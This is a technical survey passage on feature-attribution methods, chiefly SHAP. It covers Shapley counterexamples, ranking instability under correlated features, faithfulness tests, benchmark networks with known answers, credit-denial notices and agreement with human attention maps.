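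Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the example of a decision tree with two binary features. The tree outputs 1 if feature 1 is 1. If feature 1 is 0, it outputs 3/2 when feature 2 is 1 and −1/2 when feature 2 is 0. All four inputs are equally likely, and the task is to explain the output of 1 at (1, 1).

| Features known | Expected output | Do they guarantee an output of 1? |
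|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | No |
| Feature 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Feature 2 | 5/4 | No |
| Both | 1 | Yes |

Feature 1 raises the expected output by 1/4 if it joins first and lowers it by 1/4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 adds 1/2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its value is 1/4. Yet at this input feature 1 alone determines the output, because changing feature 2 does nothing as long as feature 1 stays at 1. Someone who used the Shapley values to decide which feature to change would wrongly pick feature 2.

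Because the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions agree, so switching between them doesn't help. The error can also be arbitrarily large. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes a family of such trees, in which the outputs on the side where feature 1 is 0 are 1 + 2α and 1 − 6α. Feature 1 always gets a Shapley value of 0 and feature 2 gets α. With α = 100, feature 2 gets 100 because of outputs of 201 and −599, which this input can't reach unless feature 1 changes. The problem also occurs beyond trees and binary features, since Létoffé and colleagues construct a continuous function of two real-valued features that gives the same values of 0 and 1/4.

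They blame the value function for these results and keep Shapley's rule for dividing credit. In their replacement game, a coalition is worth 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values of this game are their corrected SHAP scores. In the example, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. Political scientists measure voting power with similar games, in which a coalition either has enough votes to win or doesn't.

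The correction guarantees that a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, which is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction but would no longer do so if any feature were removed from the set. Equivalently, it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values we could change to get a different prediction. At (1, 1), the only set of either kind contains just feature 1.

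A defender of SHAP can reply that it divides the distance between the prediction and the average among the features, and was never meant to identify what guarantees a prediction. In the example, that distance is only 1/4. Feature 1's value of zero is the average of what it gets when (1, 1) is compared with each baseline separately. It gets +1/2 against (0, 0), because the output there is much lower, −1/2 against (0, 1), where the output is higher, and nothing against the two baselines in which it is already 1. These effects cancel, so zero is a correct answer to the question of how far feature 1 moves this prediction from the average.

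The reply is sound, but the practical point still holds. The converse of the dummy axiom is false, so an auditor can't use a Shapley value of zero to show that a model ignored someone's gender. A nonzero value also doesn't show that changing the feature would change the prediction being explained.

The corrected scores have no sign and no units, and they add up to 1 for any model that isn't constant, so an applicant can't learn from them which features lowered her credit score or by how many points. They can also be equal for features whose effects differ greatly in size. In the linear model 100*x*₁ + *x*₂, neither feature alone fixes the output exactly, so each gets 1/2. Létoffé and colleagues let the analyst set a tolerance for small changes in the output. If the tolerance is wide enough to cover the effect of *x*₂, the scores jump to 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂.

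For complex models, checking a guarantee over all possible inputs takes too long, so the nuSHAP software checks it against a sample. This brings back the problem of too few matching cases. If only one person in the sample has a particular income, that income appears to guarantee the result.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular data sets and a set of handwritten digits, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1 that focuses on the top five features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classified irises, 0.37 for a logistic regression on census incomes, and 0 for a neural network that classified digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools, which is too sweeping given the result for irises, and they call for researchers to reassess the main findings of the many publications that rely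 on SHAP. But we would expect low overlap between two methods that measure different things. A reassessment makes sense where researchers took a SHAP value of zero as proof that a feature was irrelevant, or a high rank as proof that it decided the outcome.

### Rankings of correlated features

Many studies average the absolute Shapley values over a data set to rank the features by importance, instead of explaining single predictions. If two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either, and retraining may change which one it relies on. Caraker and colleagues retrained a classifier 50 times on a well-known set of breast cancer measurements. Two of the measurements, a tumour's largest perimeter and largest area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order in the importance ranking was almost random from one retrained model to the next.

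The theorem of Caraker and colleagues concerns three properties of a ranking:

- Faithful: if feature *j* has a higher importance than feature *k* in a model, *j* ranks above *k*.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of Bilodeau and colleagues.)

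The proof assumes the Rashomon property, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Under this property, for two features *j* and *k* in the same correlated group, some model gives *j* the higher importance and another gives it to *k*. A complete ranking must rank one above the other, say *j* above *k*. If the ranking is stable, *j* also ranks above *k* for the model that gives *k* the higher importance, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. Therefore no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. The argument uses nothing specific to Shapley values, so it applies to any measure of importance.

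Caraker and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their project contains 305 checked theorems and lemmas, and the checking exposed two contradictions in an early version of their assumptions. The main theorem's conclusion follows from the Rashomon property, with no further assumptions about models. Whether real models have this property is an empirical question.

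Some of their other results, such as formulas for how boosted trees divide their splits between correlated features, do depend on further axioms. The formulas imply that at a correlation of 0.9, the favoured feature gets 5.3 times as many splits as another feature in its group. In their own simulations, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. The formulas follow from the axioms, but the axioms describe an idealized form of boosting.

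The premise of the main theorem is easiest to defend when two features are interchangeable, so that swapping them doesn't change the distribution of the data. If the training procedure also treats all columns alike, either feature is equally likely to rank higher, and two retrained models disagree on the order half the time. Correlation alone isn't enough. In a set of 32,581 consumer loans, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much and their order stayed stable. The paper's subtitle, which rules out a faithful, stable and complete ranking "under collinearity", is therefore broader than the theorem.

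Caraker and colleagues also argue that conditional Shapley values don't avoid the problem when the features have equal causal effects. Their proof starts from a model in which the two features have different conditional values. No such model exists for exact copies, because the conditional version always gives copies equal credit. The resulting tie avoids the contradiction but leaves the ranking incomplete. For features that are similar but not identical, the conditional values can differ and the order can flip. Their experiments don't resolve the matter, because they used a mode of the SHAP software that, as they acknowledge, doesn't exactly implement the conditional version.

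### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets to find out how common unstable rankings are. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, changing only the random seed, and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. They called a data set unstable if, for at least one such pair, the two features were in the less common order in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20).

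| Number of features | Data sets | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 (93%) |
| **All** | **77** | **52 (68%)** |

The 68% is the share of data sets with at least one unstable pair of features, not the share of rankings or pairs that are unstable. A data set counts even if both features in the pair rank near the bottom, and data sets with more features have many more pairs that could be unstable. Most of the data sets come from a collection for comparing algorithms, so they may not be typical of data used in practice. When the researchers repeated the analysis on eight data sets with three different model settings, between 50% and 75% were unstable.

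The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models often fail to reveal an unstable pair. It gives the chance of detection as 60% in one place and 32% in another. According to its power table, 32% applies to a pair whose less common order has a true frequency of 10%, and 60% to one with a frequency of 15%. But sampling error can also make pairs look less stable than they are. A pair with a true frequency of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and if 50 such pairs were independent, at least one would cross it 98% of the time. The survey is good evidence that unstable pairs are common in wide tables, but it doesn't establish 68% as a lower bound.

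### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train several models with different seeds and average the importance of each feature across them. They call this DASH, for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. The variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of models *M*. To keep the chance of putting two features in the wrong order below 5%, they estimate that the analyst needs

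$$M\;\ge\;2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the true gap between the two features' importance and σ is the standard deviation of that gap from one retrained model to the next.

They recommend averaging over at least 25 models and state that this brings the rate of reversals below 1%, but on simulated data it cut the rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. For the tumour's perimeter and area, the rate was still 30%. The gap between those two is only about 0.15 standard deviations, so by the formula, they would need about 120 models.

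If two features are truly interchangeable, the gap is zero and no number of models is enough to settle their order. Their averages get closer together, but which one comes out slightly ahead remains random. The ranking becomes stable only when the analyst declares a tie. Caraker and colleagues use a statistical test, declaring a tie if the gap between the two averages is less than 1.96 standard errors. This gives up completeness, which is probably the easiest of the three properties to do without, since the order within a tied pair depended only on the random seed.

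The average also depends on which models go into it. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) discusses importance measured over a whole set of nearly equally good trees. Such a set can contain many trees that look different but make the same prediction for every input. Each duplicate is counted separately, so the result can partly reflect how many ways the same function can be written as a tree.

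Averaged SHAP values describe what the training procedure tends to produce, but a decision usually comes from one model. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender that had to give each rejected applicant the main reason for the decision. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason depended on which of 25 equally plausible models the lender used. Averaging gave every applicant one stable answer, which sometimes named several kinds of income as tied. But if the model that rejected an applicant used her salary and ignored her bonus, an explanation that names both is wrong about that model. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own SHAP values next to the average, with a warning that the order of the features may change after retraining.

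## Testing attributions against the model

Counterexamples show how an attribution can mislead, but they don't measure how well one describes a particular trained network. To measure that, researchers change the network's input and check whether the output changes as the attribution implies, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation looks right. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications on such automatic evaluation and sorted their measures into 41 groups.

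### Four common measures

These tests can also use game notation. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class, when only the features in *S* are present. As in SHAP, whoever runs the test must choose what replaces the absent features.

Infidelity treats an attribution as a forecast. If a test removes a random set of features *S*, the output should fall by the sum of their attributions, and infidelity is the average squared error of that forecast:

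$$\text{infidelity}=E_S\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-\big[v(N)-v(N\setminus S)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

The general definition also allows other changes to the input, such as adding noise. Lower is better.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness ignore the sizes of the attributions and score a selected set of features *R*, usually the few that rank highest:

$$\text{sufficiency}=v(N)-v(R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=v(N)-v(N\setminus R)$$

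Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the selected features are kept, and comprehensiveness is the drop when they are removed. Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are good.

Deletion and insertion curves extend the same ideas to the whole feature ranking. A deletion test removes features in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the model's output. If the ranking is good, the output drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores features in the same order, so a large area indicates a good ranking. Many benchmarks report the insertion area minus the deletion area as a single faithfulness score.

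### How the measures conflict

Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two features is present, and the input has both. An explanation that names only feature 1 has a sufficiency of 0, the best possible, because feature 1 alone keeps the output at 1. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible, because feature 2 keeps the output at 1 when feature 1 is removed. The Shapley value of each feature is 0.5.

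Infidelity doesn't settle the matter, because it depends on which removals the test includes:

| Attribution to each feature | Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | Infidelity, removing one or both, equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 1/2 (Shapley) | 1/4 | 1/6 |

If the test removes only one feature at a time, the output never changes, and the best attribution gives each feature zero. If the test also removes both features together, the best attribution gives each 1/3. The Shapley value is the best attribution only if the test requires an exact prediction for removing both.

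In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega construct a four-feature model for which a different explanation ranks first on each of three measures. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, which is 20 when all four are present. The infidelity test removes one feature at a time.

| Attributions to features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
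|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because an explanation can be interpreted in more than one way. Every number in the table is exact, so more precise measurement wouldn't help. A list of two features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. A list of numbers could be a forecast of what happens when features change, or just a ranking. Each measure tests one of these interpretations, so choosing a measure means deciding what the explanation is supposed to mean.

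### Randomising the weights

Another test changes the model instead of the input. Replacing a trained network's weights with random ones erases everything it has learned, so a faithful attribution should change a great deal. A method that produces nearly the same map for both networks can't be describing what the trained one learned. It might just be tracing the outline of the object in the picture, which would look convincing with any network.

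Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, ran a version of this test on 100 ImageNet photographs. They calculated the rank correlation between attributions for the original network and for a randomised one, so a score near zero is a pass. Grad-SHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, scored 0.015, integrated gradients 0.016, and a plain gradient map 0.075. The test is easy to pass, though, since random numbers would also score about zero.

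### Networks with a known answer

We could check a network's attributions directly if we knew which features it uses. One approach is to train a network on a data set designed so that only certain features matter, but the network may learn a shortcut and ignore some of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge. If we judged attributions by the design of the data set, we would therefore wrongly reject one that ignored the centre.

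They therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and its task is to name the most common colour in an image of coloured patches on a plain background. Its early layers detect specific colours. For each of the three colour channels, a small circuit outputs 1 if the pixel has exactly the target value and 0 otherwise. With *I* for these outputs, the detector for a colour is

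$$C=\text{ReLU}(I_R+I_G+I_B-2)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 only if all three channels match. Later layers count the matching pixels, and a final step turns the counts into probabilities that add up to 1. Every pixel of the target colour therefore raises that colour's probability by the same amount as any other, every pixel of a rival colour lowers it, and the background has no effect.

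Zhang and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 1 by how well its map overlapped with the relevant pixels, with a pass mark of 0.5. Deep SHAP passed when they ignored the signs of the attributions but failed when they scored positive and negative pixels separately, because it often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Exact Shapley values with the true background as the baseline would get every sign right, because adding a pixel of the target colour to any coalition raises the probability. The errors must therefore come from Deep SHAP's approximation or its reference input, not from the Shapley value itself.

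The other results also depended on settings. Integrated gradients passed when its baseline was the true background, a very dark grey, but failed when it was black, the usual default. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into regions.

*AttributionLab* can also test the tests, because the true ranking of the methods is known. In one version of the network, unfamiliar colours set off extra channels with random connections, to imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on inputs unlike their training data. The researchers then compared each measure's ranking of the methods with the true one:

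| Measure | Rank correlation, well-behaved network | Rank correlation, network that reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N, which correlates the summed attributions of a set of features with the effect of removing them, was the most reliable test. Once the network reacted to unfamiliar inputs, the researchers could learn almost nothing from insertion about which attribution methods were right.

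In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) apply the known-answer approach to a range of small problems, each isolating one kind of behaviour. Most use hand-built networks with ten inputs, and the score is the mean squared error against the expected attribution. They also fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to give a fixed response whenever the prompt contains a trigger word. In the last column, a score of 1 means the attribution falls entirely on the trigger.

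| Method | Features that cancel others | Interacting features | Boolean OR | Trigger word (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.67 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.352 | 0.14 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.04 |

Kernel SHAP probably did poorly because it had too few samples. Its linear regression recovers the exact Shapley values of any game if it includes every coalition, and Shapley sampling, which estimates the same values, did far better. So the explanation Lee and colleagues give, that Kernel SHAP uses a linear model for nonlinear behaviour, can't be complete.

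Integrated gradients did best on interacting features, where a category determines how much weight the model gives a number. That doesn't prove the Shapley method wrong, because a joint effect has no single correct division and the answer key is based on an assumed one. For the trigger word, the simple method of removing one word at a time did best, with a perfect score, as we would expect when a single word decides the output. But the same method gives both features zero in the either-or example.

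The benchmark also exposed a bug in a widely used library, which applied one of DeepLIFT's normalisation steps in the wrong place. The library's version had an error of 62.9 on a problem that the corrected version solved perfectly.

### How Shapley methods score on trained models

To test attributions on trained models, researchers have to resort to deletion, insertion and related measures. The results depend heavily on which Shapley estimator they use.

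Møller and colleagues tested nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers (ResNet50, ConvNeXt, VGG16 and a vision transformer). Grad-SHAP ranked eighth, with an average insertion-minus-deletion score of 0.343. Integrated gradients scored 0.374, and RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of the image, scored 0.422. The researchers' own method, Ra-NEM, which they had trained to maximise this kind of score, ranked first with 0.494.

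Shapley values can work well on images. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), Shapley values estimated by sampling beat integrated gradients on all three ImageNet classifiers in a test that replaced image patches in order of rank. Grad-SHAP's low score may therefore reflect its approximation. The sampling was so slow that the researchers ran it on only 500 of their 5,000 images.

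*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared attribution methods for text on 100 examples, using the model Tev1-0.8B. Kernel SHAP and LIME both beat removing one word at a time on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion, but neither clearly beat the other. On one task, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.211 for Kernel SHAP and 0.194 for LIME. A variant of SHAP that works in log-odds did slightly better, with 0.180.

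Results on tabular data are mixed. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the average change in the prediction as features were deleted in a given order. In a model of mobile phone prices, SHAP and LIME scored 0.980, against 0.666 for a random order. They scored the same because they ranked the features identically, although they divided the credit differently. A deletion test uses only the ranking, so it can't check whether an applicant lost 12 points because of her income. In a model of retail orders, TreeSHAP scored 0.390 and a random order 0.325, a much smaller advantage. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) found that SHAP's average insertion score was worse than random. That test replaced absent features with random draws from a normal distribution.

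Researchers have also begun applying SHAP to features inside a model, such as patterns of activity extracted by a second network. They can switch off one of these features and measure the effect directly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that SHAP's rankings disagreed with the measured effects. SHAP was fairly good at finding the features that responded when the researchers added sentiment to a text (0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but close to chance when they deleted sentiment (0.51 to 0.52).

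### How far methods disagree

An analyst usually has several explanations of the same prediction but no benchmark for the model at hand. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The interviewees counted it as a conflict when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but 24 of the 25 thought the attribution values couldn't be compared across methods.

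Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four data sets and found that the methods often disagreed, for every type of model and data they tried. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as a median rank correlation below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, who in 86% of their responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

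In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME disagreed moderately about a credit-risk model. Their rankings, based on 100 applicants, shared eight of their top ten features. Kendall's rank correlation among those eight was only 0.43, and eight features are too few to distinguish that from chance. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. An auditor could use either method to get a shortlist of features, but the two would give different answers about the main factor.

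Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong about the model. In the sickness score example, LIME and the Shapley value gave the symptoms opposite signs because they measure different things. Two methods may also agree because they share a baseline or a weakness, so agreement doesn't show that they are right.

### Unfamiliar inputs and favoured methods

When a deletion test blacks out part of a photograph, the output may fall because the model has lost evidence or because it wasn't trained on photographs with black holes. The test can't distinguish between these causes. The shape of a hole can also carry information. For example, if a ranking deletes exactly the pixels of a bird, a bird-shaped hole remains. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that the shape of the removed area strongly affects the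 results.

Some researchers retrain the model on images with the same parts removed, so that the holes are no longer unfamiliar. But this tests a new model, which may have learned to use evidence that the original ignored.

The filling that replaces deleted pixels also affects which method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images and found that the deletion ranking changed considerably with the filling. Insertion rankings were more stable, but for a bad reason, since 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range. None of the usual fillings removed the information in a region while keeping the image within the normal range. With most of them, the network confidently assigned a class even to an image made entirely of filling.

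Picard and colleagues prove that the problem arises even in a linear model. Suppose the model multiplies two features by weights of 3 and 1, and their values are 1 and 5. Setting each feature to zero lowers the output by 3 and 5 respectively, so the second matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first matters more. Methods that multiply weight by value therefore score best when the test sets features to zero, while methods that report the weight alone score best when it adds noise.

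The choice of filling doesn't always change the order of the methods. Møller and colleagues tried three fillings on ConvNeXt, and the scores changed but the order remained Ra-NEM, RISE, then integrated gradients. In the tests on Tev1-0.8B, replacing words with a mask token instead of deleting them lowered Kernel SHAP's comprehensiveness on one task from 0.658 to 0.584, but Kernel SHAP still beat one-at-a-time removal. Large gaps between a few methods seem less likely to change with the filling than small differences in a long ranking.

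A test can also share its assumptions with the method it evaluates. Suppose an infidelity test fills in absent features exactly as SHAP does and weights the removals by the Shapley kernel. If an attribution has the right total, its error in predicting the effect of removing a set *S* is the same size as its error in fitting the value of the remaining features. The kernel also gives a coalition and its complement the same weight. The test therefore measures the same quantity that Kernel SHAP minimises, so among attributions with the right total, the Shapley values will score best on any model. This result confirms that the software has estimated the values well, but it is no evidence that SHAP is more faithful than methods that define absence differently.

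Every filling defines some game, so we can't avoid this by finding a neutral one. It is better to choose the comparison that the reader of the explanation needs and use it in both the method and the test.

### The case of credit denials

In the United States, a lender that denies credit must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, so the notice has to be faithful to the lender's model. The interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons.

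Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a Shapley method for this in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses the single-baseline Shapley value to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing factors this way amounts to ranking possible notices by a faithfulness measure, which correlates the fall in the applicant's risk score with the fraction of the named factors that the test has replaced. They then ask which parts of that measure can be justified by the notice's purpose.

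The purpose of a notice can guide the choice of reference profile. A notice explains why the lender denied an application instead of approving it, partly to show applicants where they fell short, so a reference just above the approval threshold suits it better than an applicant with excellent credit. The official interpretation gives some support for this choice, but not conclusive support. One of its example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, while the other uses the average of all applicants. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every input.

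The purpose doesn't determine how to treat interactions. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, while either alone would add nothing. A past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
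| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gave two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries, but correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had the wrong figure for her use of credit, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it would fail when the model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad and both are. Correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. The rules require the lender to disclose the principal reasons, but they don't specify whether a reason is principal because of its share of the total or because of what the applicant could gain by correcting it.

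## Comparing attributions with what people find important

To measure how well an attribution agrees with human perception, researchers collect human importance maps, which record the parts of an input that people looked at, marked or needed for a task. They then score how closely the attribution matches these maps. Deletion tests and hand-built networks, which measure faithfulness to the model, don't require data from people.

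### How researchers collect human maps

| Method | What people do | What the map records |
|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Look at an image while a camera follows their eyes | Where they looked, and for how long |
| Unblurring | Sharpen parts of a blurred image until they can answer a question | Which parts they chose to inspect |
| Clicking | Select the parts they consider most useful | What they believe matters |
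| Random reveals ("Bubbles") | Try to recognise an object from a few visible patches | Which parts they needed |
| Object outlines | Trace an object or draw a box around it | Where the object is |
| Highlighted words | Mark the words that justify a label | Which words they would give as reasons |

Maps of what people find important in an image can differ considerably depending on how importance is measured. Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, compared six maps for each of 25 images. Three came from eye-tracking tasks. The others came from ratings of small patches, a test of whether people noticed that a dot had moved, and a test of how well they remembered a dot's position. Correlations between the maps ranged from 0.14 to 0.86. The eye-tracking maps agreed well with each other but hardly at all with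 the memory maps.

Gaze also depends on what people are trying to do. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tracked the eyes of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Some described the whole scene, while others described what a person in the picture was paying attention to. Even when averaged over everyone who did the same task, the gaze maps for the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.66.

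An object's outline is a poor guide to what people use to recognise it. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) showed people images for a tenth of a second and asked which of two objects they had seen. When the images showed only the object, people were right 93% of the time, but the pattern of difficulty across images had a correlation of only 0.38 with the pattern for the full images. When the images showed only the regions found by the Bubbles method, accuracy was lower (83%) but the correlation was higher (0.56). Part of the gap between the correlations may arise because accuracy near 100% leaves little variation to correlate. Bubbles maps also require many trials, about 36,000 for 40 images.

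For text, the agreement between attributions and human judgements depends heavily on how many words people mark. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared data sets in which the marked words made up 19% of the text in social media posts labelled for hate speech and 46% in film reviews. When several people mark the same post, researchers can keep every word that anyone marked or only those that everyone marked, and an attribution may match one version much better than the other.

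### Scoring the overlap

The pointing game counts how often the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside the object's outline or box. An energy-based version measures the share of the total attribution that falls inside. An uninformative map can score fairly well on this version because objects often fill much of a photograph. In *FovEx* (Panda, Vilas and colleagues, 2024), maps made for a randomly chosen class had 36% of their attribution inside the right box, compared with 42% for Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses gradients at one of a network's last layers.

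Other scores compare whole maps. Rank correlation compares the order in which two maps place the pixels and ignores the sizes of the values. Similarity scores scale each map to add up to 100% and measure how much the two overlap. If people's attention to four regions divides into 26%, 24%, 26% and 24%, and the attribution divides into 26%, 26%, 24% and 24%, the maps overlap by 98% but their correlation is zero. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, found this pattern in Vision Mamba, a recent type of image network, whose maps had near-perfect overlap with human gaze and almost no correlation with it.

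Scores for text usually count the words that both the person and the attribution pick out as important. If a person marks four words and the attribution's top four include two of them, the overlap is 2 out of 6 distinct words, or 1/3. F1, another common score, is 1/2 here. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) points out that such counts don't reflect degrees of importance and depend on fixed cut-offs. An alternative is to measure how well the attribution ranks the marked words above the rest, over all cut-offs.

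People also disagree with each other, which limits how high a score we can expect. In the study by Christian and colleagues, the gaze maps of two people doing the same task had an average rank correlation of only 0.27 or 0.25, depending on the task. Christian and colleagues therefore report each model's score as a percentage of this human ceiling. Their best model reached 89%, but its correlation with individual people was just 0.24. The ceiling is also lenient, because an average over many people usually predicts one person's gaze better than another single person does. A good map could therefore score over 100%.

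A map can score well on agreement with people by spreading importance widely. Christian and colleagues trained four captioning models. The two that matched human gaze best (81–89% of the ceiling, against 47–74% for the others) spread their attention widely and changed it less between the two tasks than people did. The study compared the models' internal attention weights rather than Shapley values, but the same scoring problem applies to any attribution.

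### Shapley values and human maps for images

*Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) compared Shapley values for models that answer questions about images with people's choices of the most influential parts of each image. The researchers divided each image into 144 patches and asked 60 annotators questions such as "Is there a snowboard in the image?" The annotators picked the three patches that had most influenced their answer, but could skip an image if they didn't see the object or if it covered too many patches to choose from. From 6,000 annotations, the researchers kept 891 images with more than four annotators each, and used the three patches with the most votes in each image.

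To explain a model's answer, they hid random sets of patches 1,000 times and trained a small network to predict how likely the model was to give the same answer. They then estimated Shapley values for the small network. The table gives two distances, measured in patch widths: the distance from the model's top patch to the nearest human choice, and the shortest distance between any of the model's top three patches and any of the three human choices. LVLM-Interpret is an earlier tool based on the models' internal attention.

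| Model | Shapley, top patch | Shapley, top three | LVLM-Interpret, top patch | LVLM-Interpret, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.39 | 3.64 | 1.63 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 0.90 | 0.33 | 3.65 | 1.64 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 0.90 | 0.38 | 3.50 | 1.70 |
| ShareGPT4V-13B | 1.14 | 0.45 | 3.75 | 1.77 |

The top-three distance is lenient because it is zero whenever a single patch matches. Still, two different patches are at least one width apart, so an average of 0.39 means that the model's top three and the human three shared a patch in at least 61% of the images. The comparison with LVLM-Interpret is less informative, because its distance of 3.5 to 3.7 widths is easy to beat. A map that always pointed to the centre of the image would be about 4.6 widths from a randomly chosen patch, and closer if photographers tend to centre their subjects.

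The Shapley maps also passed a deletion test. Removing the 10% of pixels they ranked highest sharply reduced the probability of the model's answer, while removing the 90% they ranked lowest barely changed it. Most likely, these models usually rely on the object when asked whether it is there. When they don't, a faithful map should differ from what people find important. In one failure case, a model wrongly answered that a picture contained no remote control, and the Shapley values highlighted the wrist of the woman holding it. In another, a model reported a car that wasn't there, and the map highlighted a truck.

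Muzellec and colleagues showed people only the pixels that an attribution ranked highest, instead of comparing maps, and checked whether the images they found hard were the same ones they found hard in full. They chose which attributions to show by first running a similar test between pairs of neural networks, with 11 networks and 12 attribution methods. The average correlation ranged from 0.66 for deconvolution, an early gradient-based method, to 0.73 for a smoothed gradient, and Gradient SHAP ranked sixth. The 56 human participants saw images masked with only the best and worst methods, so the experiment doesn't measure how well Shapley values match human vision.

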